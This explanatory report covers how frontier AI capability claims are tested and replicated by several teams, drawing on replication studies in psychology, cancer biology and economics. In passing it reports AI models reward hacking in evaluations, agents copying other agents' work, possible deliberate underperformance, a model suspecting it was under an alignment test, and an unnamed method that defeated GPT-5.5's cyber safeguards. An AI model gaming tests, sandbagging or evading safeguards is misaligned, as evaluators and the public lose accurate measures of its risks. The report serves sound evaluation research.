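# Checking frontier AI capability claims by multi-team replication

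## Capability claims and what it means to replicate them

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before these companies release a model, they test whether it could cause serious harm or help someone cause it, for instance by breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. They then publish their conclusions. A capability claim is a published statement that a model can, or cannot, do a given kind of task to a given standard. Companies and governments rely partly on these claims when they decide on a release.

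Most of these claims appear in a system card, a document that a lab publishes with a new model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), system cards usually include the results of pre-release tests, basic facts about how the company trained the model, and the model's potential limitations.

The claims are based on dangerous capability evaluations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and the methods in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* range from automatically marked question sets to uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. Many claims about cyberattacks rest on agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps with no human guiding it.

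### From a task to a score

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a company's network. They build a small isolated network, plant a weakness in it, and hide a string of characters on a server that an outsider should not be able to reach. The model passes if it returns the string. Security trainers use the same format for people and call it capture-the-flag.

The testers first pick a checkpoint, one fixed version of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Several checkpoints may carry the same product name. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based its September observations about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot, some weeks before the November release. The Future of Life Institute (2025) records that OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. A score applies only to the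 checkpoint tested, so extending it to the released product assumes that later training changed nothing relevant.

A model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that turns that text into action. It sends the model its instructions, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output, and may add memory, tools or retries. The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. On SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks, AISI found that in late 2024 the best harness from outside developers gave an average success rate almost 40% above that of the strongest model in a minimal harness. AISI's later tests suggested the gap was narrowing.

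The testers also set a budget that limits the model's tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), attempts, running time and cost. They then try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, by rewording unclear instructions, repairing tools the model struggles to use, and trying several strategies. If the model refuses hacking requests, they may also need a version without its safeguards, because refusing a task scores zero, the same as being unable to do it.

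The model then scans the network, tries a password, reads an error message, and writes a small program, continuing until it finds the string or exhausts its budget. The harness keeps a transcript of everything the model wrote and did. Testers repeat the run because a model does not behave identically each time; AISI normally runs each task ten times per model. The task's score is the share of runs that succeed, and testers average the scores over many tasks to get an overall figure. Careful testers read transcripts before they trust that figure. A run may have failed because a tool crashed, or succeeded through reward hacking, which means earning the credit by a shortcut instead of doing the work, such as finding the string in a leftover log file.

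Even a clean score may resolve little about a model's capabilities. METR (2026) reported in June that it had run Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish the bound without more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on other evidence, including the model's poor choices on an open-ended research task, the trend across earlier models, and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

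### From a score to a claim and a decision

Saying that a model falls below a danger threshold is a judgement about what its test score means. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls a bare percentage descriptive, and calls a claim normative when its authors use it to argue that a model is below a threshold, adequately safeguarded or fit for release.

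The thresholds come from the labs' own safety frameworks, which set out how each company will handle severe risks. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks centre on conditional promises. For example, a company might promise to tighten its security and restrict what users can do if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. Unlike risk rules in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk threshold, so someone has to judge whether a set of test results meets the condition.

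Anthropic made such a decision for its release of 9 November 2026. One of its thresholds, CB-2, concerns the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on two research scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths, and graders marked their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. The graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without it. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

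Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews system cards, agrees with that verdict but asks what higher score would have reversed it, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. If a second team replicated the test and its best report scored 5 for feasibility, nobody could tell whether that contradicted Anthropic's claim unless Anthropic had stated beforehand how scores map to verdicts. The second team would also need to know which version of the threshold applied, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy.

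The terms of release depend on such verdicts and on the safeguards that go with them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one model in two forms: Fable for all users, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and Mythos for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in those fields. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached Critical, the top level of cyber capability in its framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the launch of GPT-6 Astra confirmed that level and described stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI still released the model, but with exploit creation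 blocked at first. If OpenAI had wrongly judged the model to be below Critical, the same capability would have gone on general release without those protections. The opposite error keeps useful tools from people who defend networks.

### Reproduction, replication and robustness

Definitions of reproduction and replication vary by field. In the sense most useful for AI tests, reproduction means getting the reported result again from the original materials and procedure, for example by rescoring the lab's own transcripts. Replication means testing the same claim by collecting new results, with the same or a different procedure. A conclusion is robust if it holds under other reasonable choices, such as a larger budget or another harness.

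An invented example shows the difference between them. A lab gives a model 20 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and a limit of one million tokens per attempt. The model succeeds in 30 of the 200 attempts, or 15%. The lab has set its threshold at 50% and announces that the model falls below it.

A second team takes the lab's transcripts and scoring program and again counts 30 successes, so the result reproduces. A third team reruns the model on the same tasks with the same harness and budget and gets 33 successes, or 16.5%, so the claim replicates under the original procedure. A fourth team raises the budget to ten million tokens, gives the model a notepad to track what it has tried, and gets 116 successes, or 58%. The lab's arithmetic was correct and its draw was not unlucky, but its conclusion no longer holds after a change that a determined attacker could easily make.

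A conclusion can also hold even when the reported number fails to reproduce. If the scoring program had wrongly counted four crashed runs as successes, the correct total would be 26, and the reported 15% would not reproduce. But if every reasonable setup still left the model far below 50%, the lab's conclusion would stand.

If the lab claimed only that the model solves 15% of these tasks with this harness and one million tokens, the claim is still true after the fourth team's result. If the lab claimed that the model is below the threshold, the result shows that the claim is false, unless the lab limited the threshold to that setup.

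### Why a second team adds information

The lab in the example could respond to doubts by running more attempts itself. This would reduce chance error, which arises because the model behaves a little differently each time. It would not correct errors caused by the tasks, harness, prompts, budget or scoring rule, which the lab chose once and then kept. For example, a harness that cuts off long outputs will do so in every run.

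Some simple statistics make the difference exact. Treat a team's score as the sum of three parts: the value that all reasonable setups would give on average, a shift due to that team's choices, and chance error. Let τ be the standard deviation of the shift from team to team, and σ the standard deviation of a single run. If *k* teams choose their setups independently and each does *n* independent runs, the variance of their average score is

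τ²/*k* + σ²/(*kn*)

A single team (*k* = 1) can shrink the second term by paying for more runs, but the first term stays at τ². At a success rate of 15%, σ is about 36 percentage points. Suppose τ is 10 points. One team's standard error is then about 10.3 points with 200 runs and 10.0 with 20,000. If four teams do 50 runs each instead, the standard error falls to 5.6 points with the same 200 runs in total.

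The quantity τ is the between-team spread, also called non-standard error. A single team cannot estimate τ from its own results, however many it collects, because they all contain the same shift. Many-analyst studies, in which many teams independently answer one question from the same data, have measured it in other sciences. There is good reason to think τ is substantial in AI tests. In red-teaming, where testers act as adversaries and search for weaknesses, Bengio and colleagues report that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all significantly change the outcome.

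The arithmetic overstates the value of agreement when teams are less independent than they look. If all four teams use the lab's harness, its faults affect all their results, and their agreement adds little beyond the extra runs. An average can also be the wrong summary. If the claim is that a model cannot do something, one team's well-documented success outweighs three failures, because the other three teams may have put less effort into elicitation.

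### Who tests from outside

Outside testers include government institutes, such as AISI in the UK and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, and non-profit evaluators, of which METR is the best known. Rival labs also sometimes test each other's models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites reciprocal safety assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic. Security firms that clients hire to break into their systems can use the same skills in cyber evaluations.

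An outside test does not by itself replicate the lab's claim. In September, METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 with ten business days of access and gathered evidence on how much the model might speed up AI research. But it stated that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its findings could support or contradict the system card's general picture without showing whether Anthropic had applied its threshold correctly.

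Few outsiders have examined that question. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that external assessments of developers' compliance with their safety frameworks "so far remain limited", partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standardised external audits exist. Their judgement concerns compliance with whole frameworks, which is broader than whether one test result is correct. They also found no established way to validate, before a release, a developer's decision about which risks to accept.

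*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and an Illinois law, SB 315, now include provisions on third-party evaluation, though most outside evaluators still lack access to developers' live internal systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) found little consensus on the protocols for external evaluations, their scope, or how developers should disclose and act on the results.

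## What replication projects and many-analyst studies found

Since the early 2010s, psychologists, cancer biologists and economists have repeated one another's work on a large scale. Their results help show how often a competent second team reaches the first team's conclusion, which AI testers have barely begun to study. In some projects, teams collected new data to test a published finding. In others, called many-analyst studies, teams analyzed the same data, so their answers could differ only because of how they understood the question and handled the data.

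### Replications with new data

The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where they could get them. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reports that 97% of the original studies found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.40 in the original studies and 0.20 in the replications.

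One possible explanation is that the second teams studied different people in different places. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested this by repeating 28 published findings, each in about half of 125 samples, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the 28 effects reappeared at the conventional threshold of significance. The median difference between groups was 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications.

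Location explained little of this. *Many Labs 2* reports significant variation across samples for 11 effects. Most of these were among the largest effects, and only one was near zero overall. An effect that failed to replicate in one place therefore tended to fail in the others. Whether participants took part in a laboratory or online also made little difference.

When a finding fails to replicate, the original researchers sometimes blame the second team's protocol. Ebersole and colleagues tested that defence in *Many Labs 5* (2020), using ten of the Open Science Collaboration's replications whose designs the original researchers had criticised beforehand. Several laboratories ran each study with both the criticised protocol and a version that experts had reviewed and revised. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the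 original studies. The same complaint from an AI lab would be more credible, because changing the harness can change a model's score substantially, but running both versions side by side would test it just as well.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. Its researchers completed 50, and many of the other replications never reached the laboratory. According to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, by Errington, Denis and colleagues, this was because the original papers described none of the 193 experiments fully enough for another laboratory to design a protocol. The papers omitted details such as reagent catalogue numbers or the number of cells injected into each mouse.

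The project's researchers therefore had to ask the original authors. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or never replied. For 68% of the experiments the researchers obtained no data at all, not even averages. For 136 experiments they asked for materials they could not buy, such as particular cell lines, and the authors were willing to share for 94. Once the laboratory work began, two-thirds of the peer-reviewed protocols needed changes, and the laboratories could make only 41% of those changes.

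*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared 158 effects from the 50 completed experiments. Where the original paper had reported a positive effect, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller. Of the positive effects that the team could test, 43% were significant in the same direction in the replication, compared with the roughly 87% expected from the sample sizes if the original results and the replications were consistent. Among findings of no effect, 12 of 15 passed at least three of the five tests of success, compared with 39 of 97 positive findings. This higher rate offers limited reassurance, because a badly run experiment also tends to find no effect.

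### The SCORE programme

The newest large results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to study the credibility of social and behavioural research. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part, and *Nature* published three of the resulting papers in April 2026, one each on reproduction, replication and robustness.

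Miske, Abatayo and colleagues sampled 600 papers from 62 journals for *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*. Only 146 of the papers had available data, but for some of the others the team could rebuild the dataset from its original sources, such as a public survey. The team then tried to recompute the published results of 145 papers, and its success depended heavily on the materials it had.

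| What the team had | Exact match | Exact match or within 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Original data and code | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Original data, no code | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Source data only, dataset rebuilt | 11.0% | 38.1% |

In all three rows, the analysts tried to follow the original method. Those in the last row had only the paper's description of how the original researchers prepared the data, which was seldom enough. Researchers who share their code may also be more careful, which could explain part of the gap.

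Teams tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers using data that the original authors had not used. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports a significant result in the original direction for 49.3% of papers, and a fall in the median correlation from 0.25 to 0.10. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so small samples do not explain the failures. Some decline is normal, however, because the teams selected only positive findings, which favours results inflated by chance.

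The success rate also depended on the measure of success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applies 13 measures, which give rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most lenient pools the new data with the old, so the original result counts as evidence for itself. The strictest requires the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error. If a lab and an outside evaluator don't agree on a measure in advance, they could look at the same results and disagree in good faith about whether the claim replicated.

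### Many teams, one dataset

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked them whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds.

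Brain imaging involves a longer chain of processing steps, and so more choices. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) asked 70 teams to test nine hypotheses about where brain activity would appear, using the same set of scans. No two teams processed the scans in the same way, and their verdicts on the hypotheses varied considerably. But some teams that reached opposite verdicts had produced very similar maps of brain activity, so much of their disagreement arose when they turned their maps into yes-or-no answers.

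Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams use the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The organisers recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but together these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates.

The largest of these studies was in finance. Menkveld and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, asked 164 teams to test six hypotheses about how well a market works. They found that the spread between teams' results was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within one team's analysis. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, estimate that the study took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work.

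Organisers may have picked these questions because they expected disagreement. SCORE's robustness study avoided that problem by sampling. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), 457 analysts reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies, with at least five analysts per claim. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no clear effect, and 2% found the opposite effect. Effect sizes agreed less well, with only a third falling within 0.05 standard deviations of the original.

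All the reanalysts supported the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. If dissent were spread randomly across claims, five analysts would all have agreed with the original about 22% of the time (0.74 to the fifth power). The higher figure suggests that disagreement is concentrated in certain claims, with some holding up under almost any reasonable analysis and others depending on who does the work. Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments had unanimous support, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. Experimenters control how their data arise, which leaves later analysts fewer choices. The analysts had read the original papers, which may have led them to choose methods closer to the published one, so fully independent teams might have disagreed more.

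### What narrowed the spread

Menkveld and colleagues had their teams revise their work in stages, first after written comments from reviewers and later after reading the five papers that reviewers had rated highest. The spread between teams shrank over these stages. This does not show that the teams moved closer to the truth, because teams can also converge by copying highly rated papers.

In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2025) asked 146 teams to estimate the effect of one policy three times, leaving them fewer choices each time. The teams had few constraints in the first round. The organisers prescribed a research design in the second, and in the third they also supplied data they had already cleaned. The interquartile range of the estimates, which is the width of the band that holds the middle half, was 3.1 percentage points in the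 first round, 4.0 in the second and 2.4 in the third.

The shared design alone did not narrow the range of results, which widened in the second round. The organisers attributed this largely to teams not following the instructions exactly. Adding clean data cut the range by 40% from the second round and by a little under a quarter from the first. The teams then had practically identical samples, so the remaining variation came from later choices, such as the statistical model.

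AI systems show the same weakness in preparing data. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models write code to analyse public appointments in a Canadian province, for a total of 480 runs. Even runs with identical settings gave different estimates. The estimates fell into clusters, and the differences began mostly with early choices that the instructions left open, such as how to sort records or treat missing values. Most runs still found no significant relationship, so the conclusion varied less than the estimates.

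### Did the teams answer the same question?

A wide spread matters less if the teams were measuring different things. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) made this objection after reanalysing the football data, arguing that the question was unclear and that teams had read it in different ways. For example, one team might compare all dark-skinned players with all light-skinned players, while another compares only players in the same position and league, and both estimates can be correct. When Auspurg and Brüderl defined precisely what they wanted to estimate and used that definition to decide which factors to hold constant, the results fell within a narrow range.

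Gao and Xiao gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading data for a large US stock fund and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. The interquartile range of the agents' estimates was 10.7 percentage points a year. Almost all of that spread came from whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares. Those that used dollars found growth of about 6% a year, and those that counted shares found a decline of nearly 5%. Both can be true when the share price rises. Among agents that used the same measure, the range was at most 0.25 points, so it would be a mistake to treat the full 10.7 points as uncertainty about the market.

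But the same experiment shows the limits of the objection. On whether the market had become more efficient, no single choice explained more than 17% of the variation, and agents that agreed on the most important choice still differed widely. Among agents that measured efficiency by how well one price change predicts the next, the median estimate was positive for those that ignored the sign of this relationship and negative for those that kept it. If these count as different quantities too, then a published claim that the market became more efficient doesn't specify which quantity it means, and readers are left with the whole range of estimates.

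Fixing the quantity in advance is a more direct test. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used AI agents built on four models and working on three datasets, including the football data. They told every agent exactly what to estimate, such as the difference in the probability of a red card after adjustment for other factors. A second AI system audited each analysis for invented results, invalid methods and other faults, and passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs. Estimates still differed among the approved runs, ranging from negative to positive on a question about television news and political views.

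In another test on the football data, Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's written method and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around that team's result. This fits Auspurg and Brüderl's view that precision reduces disagreement, but the instructions had to specify the method as well as the quantity to be estimated.

Aczel and colleagues found little sign of the other half of the objection, that some teams did poor work. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher did not agree with the original result more often, though most rated themselves near the top of the scale, which makes expertise hard to study. Analyses that peer evaluators rated as high quality supported the original conclusions no more consistently than those they rated as medium. The organisers had also dropped any claim too ambiguous to match to a single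 statistical test in the original paper, but they could not test directly how much vague wording contributed to the disagreement. In the finance project, however, the spread of results was smaller among more highly rated papers.

The objection therefore applies strongly to the widest published ranges, some of which mix several questions, but it does not explain all the disagreement. Teams that agree on what to measure and pass a quality check can still reach different conclusions because of choices that few readers would notice.

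### AI agents as analysts

AI agents make it cheap to repeat a many-analyst study. Gao and Xiao modelled their experiment on the finance project, with six similar hypotheses and three stages. They used 100 agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. They ran each agent in an isolated environment because some agents in earlier trial runs had found and copied the work of others.

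In the second stage, each agent received a written review from another AI and could revise its analysis. Many did, and 42% changed the measure they used. But the spread stayed almost the same on every hypothesis, because the revisions had no common direction. On market efficiency, 39% of agents moved towards the median and 43% moved away.

In the third stage, the agents read the five highest-rated reports. Within groups that settled on the same measure, the range of estimates fell by 80 to 99%. The changes suggest imitation. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had measured how one price change predicts the next switched to the measure in the top reports. On volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the agents had found a good argument for one measure, they probably wouldn't have switched in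 both directions.

When a project lets its teams see one another's work, agreement that appears only after they have read a favoured report adds little evidence for that report's conclusion. Organisers can guard against this by recording every team's first result before sharing anything.

All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend to the data. None calculated relative changes from one period to the next, although 58% of the human teams had. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they called for an average change per year. Other choices differed by model. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one family of measures, and every Opus agent chose another. When Gao and Xiao ran 35 agents on OpenAI models, 34 of them counted volume in shares, and the range on that question shrank from 10.7 points to 1.7.

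With only the OpenAI agents, the question about volume would have looked nearly settled. A hundred copies of one model may therefore be more like one team with many runs than a hundred teams. Mixing models from several companies helps, though models trained on much of the same text may still miss the same things.

An agent's instructions can also affect its conclusions. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and urged others to search hard for supporting evidence. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The audit removed many of the worst analyses but did not eliminate the difference. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect.

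### Agents that check published work

Gao and Xiao concluded that most of their 150 agents had rediscovered the same few choices, so they designed a cheaper method. One agent lists the choices open to an analyst, a second removes the invalid ones, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the code. They applied it to ten studies from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per study. The agents reproduced the main estimates of all ten. They also calculated 1,755 alternative estimates, which showed how often each study's conclusion kept its direction and statistical significance. The most robust main result held in 78% of the alternatives. For two studies, no alternative supported the published conclusion.

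A person still has to judge such results, because the agents decided which statistical test was appropriate and a reasonable economist might have chosen another. The ten studies were also not a random sample from the journal. But all ten would have passed an ordinary reproduction check, so passing one does little to show whether a conclusion depends on one analyst's choices.

The largest automated check so far covers 4,452 replication packages, the bundles of data and code that economics journals require with an article. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, collected all available packages since 2000 from five leading journals. Their system reran the original calculations and flagged discrepancies with the published results in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78% of the total).

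An economics article and its appendix can contain hundreds of numbers, and a single mismatch in a minor table is enough to flag the article, so the figure does not mean that 78% of the articles are wrong. SCORE's higher success rates do not contradict this figure, because its teams usually checked one central claim per paper.

Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on small parts of the data. They examined 1,908 articles, whereas earlier large studies of reproducibility had typically covered dozens or hundreds. In 963 of the articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. But an estimate close to zero can double or change sign without affecting the main argument, so the system is most useful for showing human reviewers where to look.

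### How far the comparison with AI testing holds

AI evaluators make many choices like those that divided these teams, such as whether to count a crashed run as a failure and whether to discard a run in which a tool broke. These choices resemble data cleaning, and the economists' results suggest that teams should agree on them early. Thresholds cause the same trouble as they did in brain imaging. If the danger threshold is 50%, two teams that measure 48% and 52% will disagree about whether the model is dangerous, even though their measurements are close.

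Outside evaluators may also depend on the AI lab, much as the cancer biologists depended on the original authors. They may need the lab's prompts, tools, scoring rules and transcripts, and a system card seldom describes all of these fully. The dependence is greater in AI because only the lab can supply an unreleased model, while a biologist can sometimes buy a similar cell line elsewhere.

AI testers have an advantage over the sites in Many Labs 2, which each had to recruit different people. Every team can test exactly the same checkpoint, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, differences between subjects cannot be the reason.

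The failure rates from other sciences do not carry over to AI capability claims. Most of the replication projects started from positive findings, which tend to shrink when someone repeats the work. A lab's safety claim, by contrast, is often that the model cannot do something. Such a claim usually fails because a better setup has raised the score, as in the invented example of the 20 hacking tasks.

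The biggest difference from a many-analyst study is that AI evaluators produce their own data by running the model. The teams in the football study all had the same match records, so chance in those records affected them all alike. When two AI evaluators disagree, the cause may be luck in the runs, a difference in setup, or a difference in scoring. To separate these causes, organisers could first have every team score the same transcripts, which would be a true many-analyst study, and then have each team run the model itself.

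Teams can take the second step only while they still have access to the model. Psychologists could recruit new participants years after an original study, although those replicating a 2009 study about President Obama had to decide whether to still use Obama. But a lab can withdraw a model or replace the checkpoint behind its name at any time. After that, outsiders can still reanalyse any transcripts that the lab or the testers kept, but these show only what the model did with the original harness and budget, not what it would have done with better ones.

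## Stating the claim and choosing the kind of replication

Outside teams may have a model for only a few days, so they need to decide what they are testing before their access begins. Suppose a lab announces that its new model cannot carry out cyberattacks on its own. If one team asks the model to guess a weak password and another asks it to take over a bank's network, they could report opposite results and both be right.

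*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluation into parts that include the system and its operating conditions, the task, the criteria for a good result, the metric, and any baseline for comparison. A lab that leaves one of these out of its claim can answer any contrary result by saying the critics tested something else.

### From a vague claim to a testable one

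In an invented case, the lab and two outside teams replace the announcement with seven decisions.

| Part of the claim | What the teams agree |
|---|---|
| System tested | The 1 September checkpoint, without safeguards, in any harness a team can build in two weeks |
| Task population | Networks of 10 to 30 machines, like those of small companies, with publicly known flaws and nobody watching for intruders; the teams draw 40 |
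| Help given | The network's address, with no passwords, hints or human guidance |
| Budget | Ten attempts per network, each with at most ten million tokens and 24 hours |
| Success rule | In at least one attempt the model returns a hidden string, and two reviewers confirm from the transcript that it broke in |
| Comparison | Free attack software running without a model, which breaks into 4 of the 40 networks |
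| Threshold | The claim holds at 15 networks or fewer and fails at 25 or more; anything between is undecided |

The lab can now claim that this checkpoint, starting with only an address, breaks into fewer than half of small, unmonitored company networks within the stated budget. The undecided band allows for chance, because with 40 networks the standard error is about 8 percentage points when the success rate is near one half. At that level of error, 19 and 21 successes are practically the same result.

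The teams also record how they drew the networks, so that someone else can draw 40 more. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a score predicts performance on other tasks from the same set, but real-world tasks don't come from a test set. The invented claim covers small companies but not banks.

The rule for counting success can change the headline figure by a factor of several. If a model has a 15% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 80% chance of getting in at least once in ten. The teams count one success as enough because an attacker needs to get in only once.

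Even a clear count needs interpretation. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every score rests on a theory of what it means to be capable, which evaluators seldom state. A simple average, for example, treats all tasks as equally informative. In their experiments, one model was equally accurate on two sets of questions, but a statistical method that allows for difficulty gave it a lower ability score on the easier set. The network teams could account for difficulty by timing human professionals on each network and reporting results for easy and hard networks separately.

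With the lab's own harness, the model appears to break into 12 networks. The reviewers disqualify three of these successes for reward hacking, which leaves nine, so the claim holds. One outside team then builds a harness that helps the model keep track of what it has tried. With this harness, the model breaks into 27 networks on the same budget, so the claim fails.

If the outside team had needed 50 million tokens per attempt to reach 27, the claim would still have held as worded, but the lab would have had to ask whether an attacker could afford that many tokens. For this reason, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends considering the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If an attempt costs $50 and 15% of attempts succeed, a success costs about $333 on average, which would deter few criminals.

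### What each kind of claim requires

OpenAI sorts the claims that evaluators test into capability under strong elicitation, controlled comparison, and safeguard robustness, and recommends a different setup for each.

To test a claim about capability under strong elicitation, testers should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have, and explain why their setup fairly represents that user's. The invented claim about networks is of this kind, so the teams removed the safeguards and left the choice of harness open.

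A controlled comparison tests which of two models does better. Testers keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and choose one harness, or a small set, in advance. METR does this when it estimates time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a given reliability. When METR expanded its tasks and changed its software, it retested models to keep their scores comparable. But a shared harness may suit one model better than another and may understate what both can do, so such a comparison is weak evidence that either model falls below a danger threshold.

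To test safeguard robustness, evaluators leave the safeguards on and act as the strongest attacker the claim covers, within a stated budget. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single method that defeated the safeguards across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a harness that kept applying the method through long interactions. A team that tried only simple rewording might have found the same safeguards adequate. But OpenAI warns that testers with an unrealistically large budget can make an attack look more likely or more serious than it is.

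OpenAI, which has a stake in how outsiders test its models, asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. This should raise the scores of teams that would otherwise use a weak harness, but teams that use only Codex will all share any faults it has. The scheme also excludes claims about what a model tends to do without being asked, since evaluators don't yet understand how the harness affects such behaviour.

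### What successes and failures prove

If a model breaks into a network and the transcript confirms it, that one success proves the capability exists, even if other teams later fail to reproduce it. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed under the conditions its testers tried. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting a certain type of software flaw rose from 5% to 71% with a different team's harness.

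The success has to be genuine. METR initially estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but its reviewers found that some of the successes involved reward hacking, and discounting those cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Any help the model received also limits what a success shows. If testers supply a password, they haven't shown that the model could have obtained one.

One success refutes some negative claims, such as the claim that a model cannot break into any network of a certain kind. But a claim that the model breaks into fewer than half of those networks concerns a rate, so testers need results from many networks to check it.

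Failure to draw out a capability is still some evidence against it, but how much depends on who else might try. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out a danger of misuse by people if they were better than any attacker at drawing out the capability. Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version without safeguards or the chance to train the model on the dangerous task, but they lose these advantages if someone steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall well short of this standard.

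They are more pessimistic about models that act on their own, because such a model might use abilities that no tester found, or deliberately do badly on the test. The evaluator Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly by making high scores seem likely to block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. This makes its correct answers weaker evidence that it wouldn't deliberately do badly elsewhere.

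A careful report that a model lacks a capability includes the harness, the budget, the elicitation effort, and whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. If the score was still rising, OpenAI recommends calling the result a lower bound. For a positive claim, a checked transcript and a successful rerun may be enough. A negative claim is only as strong as the best attempt to refute it, so additional teams are most useful for testing negative claims.

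### Four ways to replicate a test

A second team can adopt most of the lab's choices or make nearly all of them itself. The table lists the approaches from least to most independent.

| Kind of replication | Fixed in advance | Left to the second team |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring stored transcripts | The lab's runs and the success rule | Judging each run against the rule |
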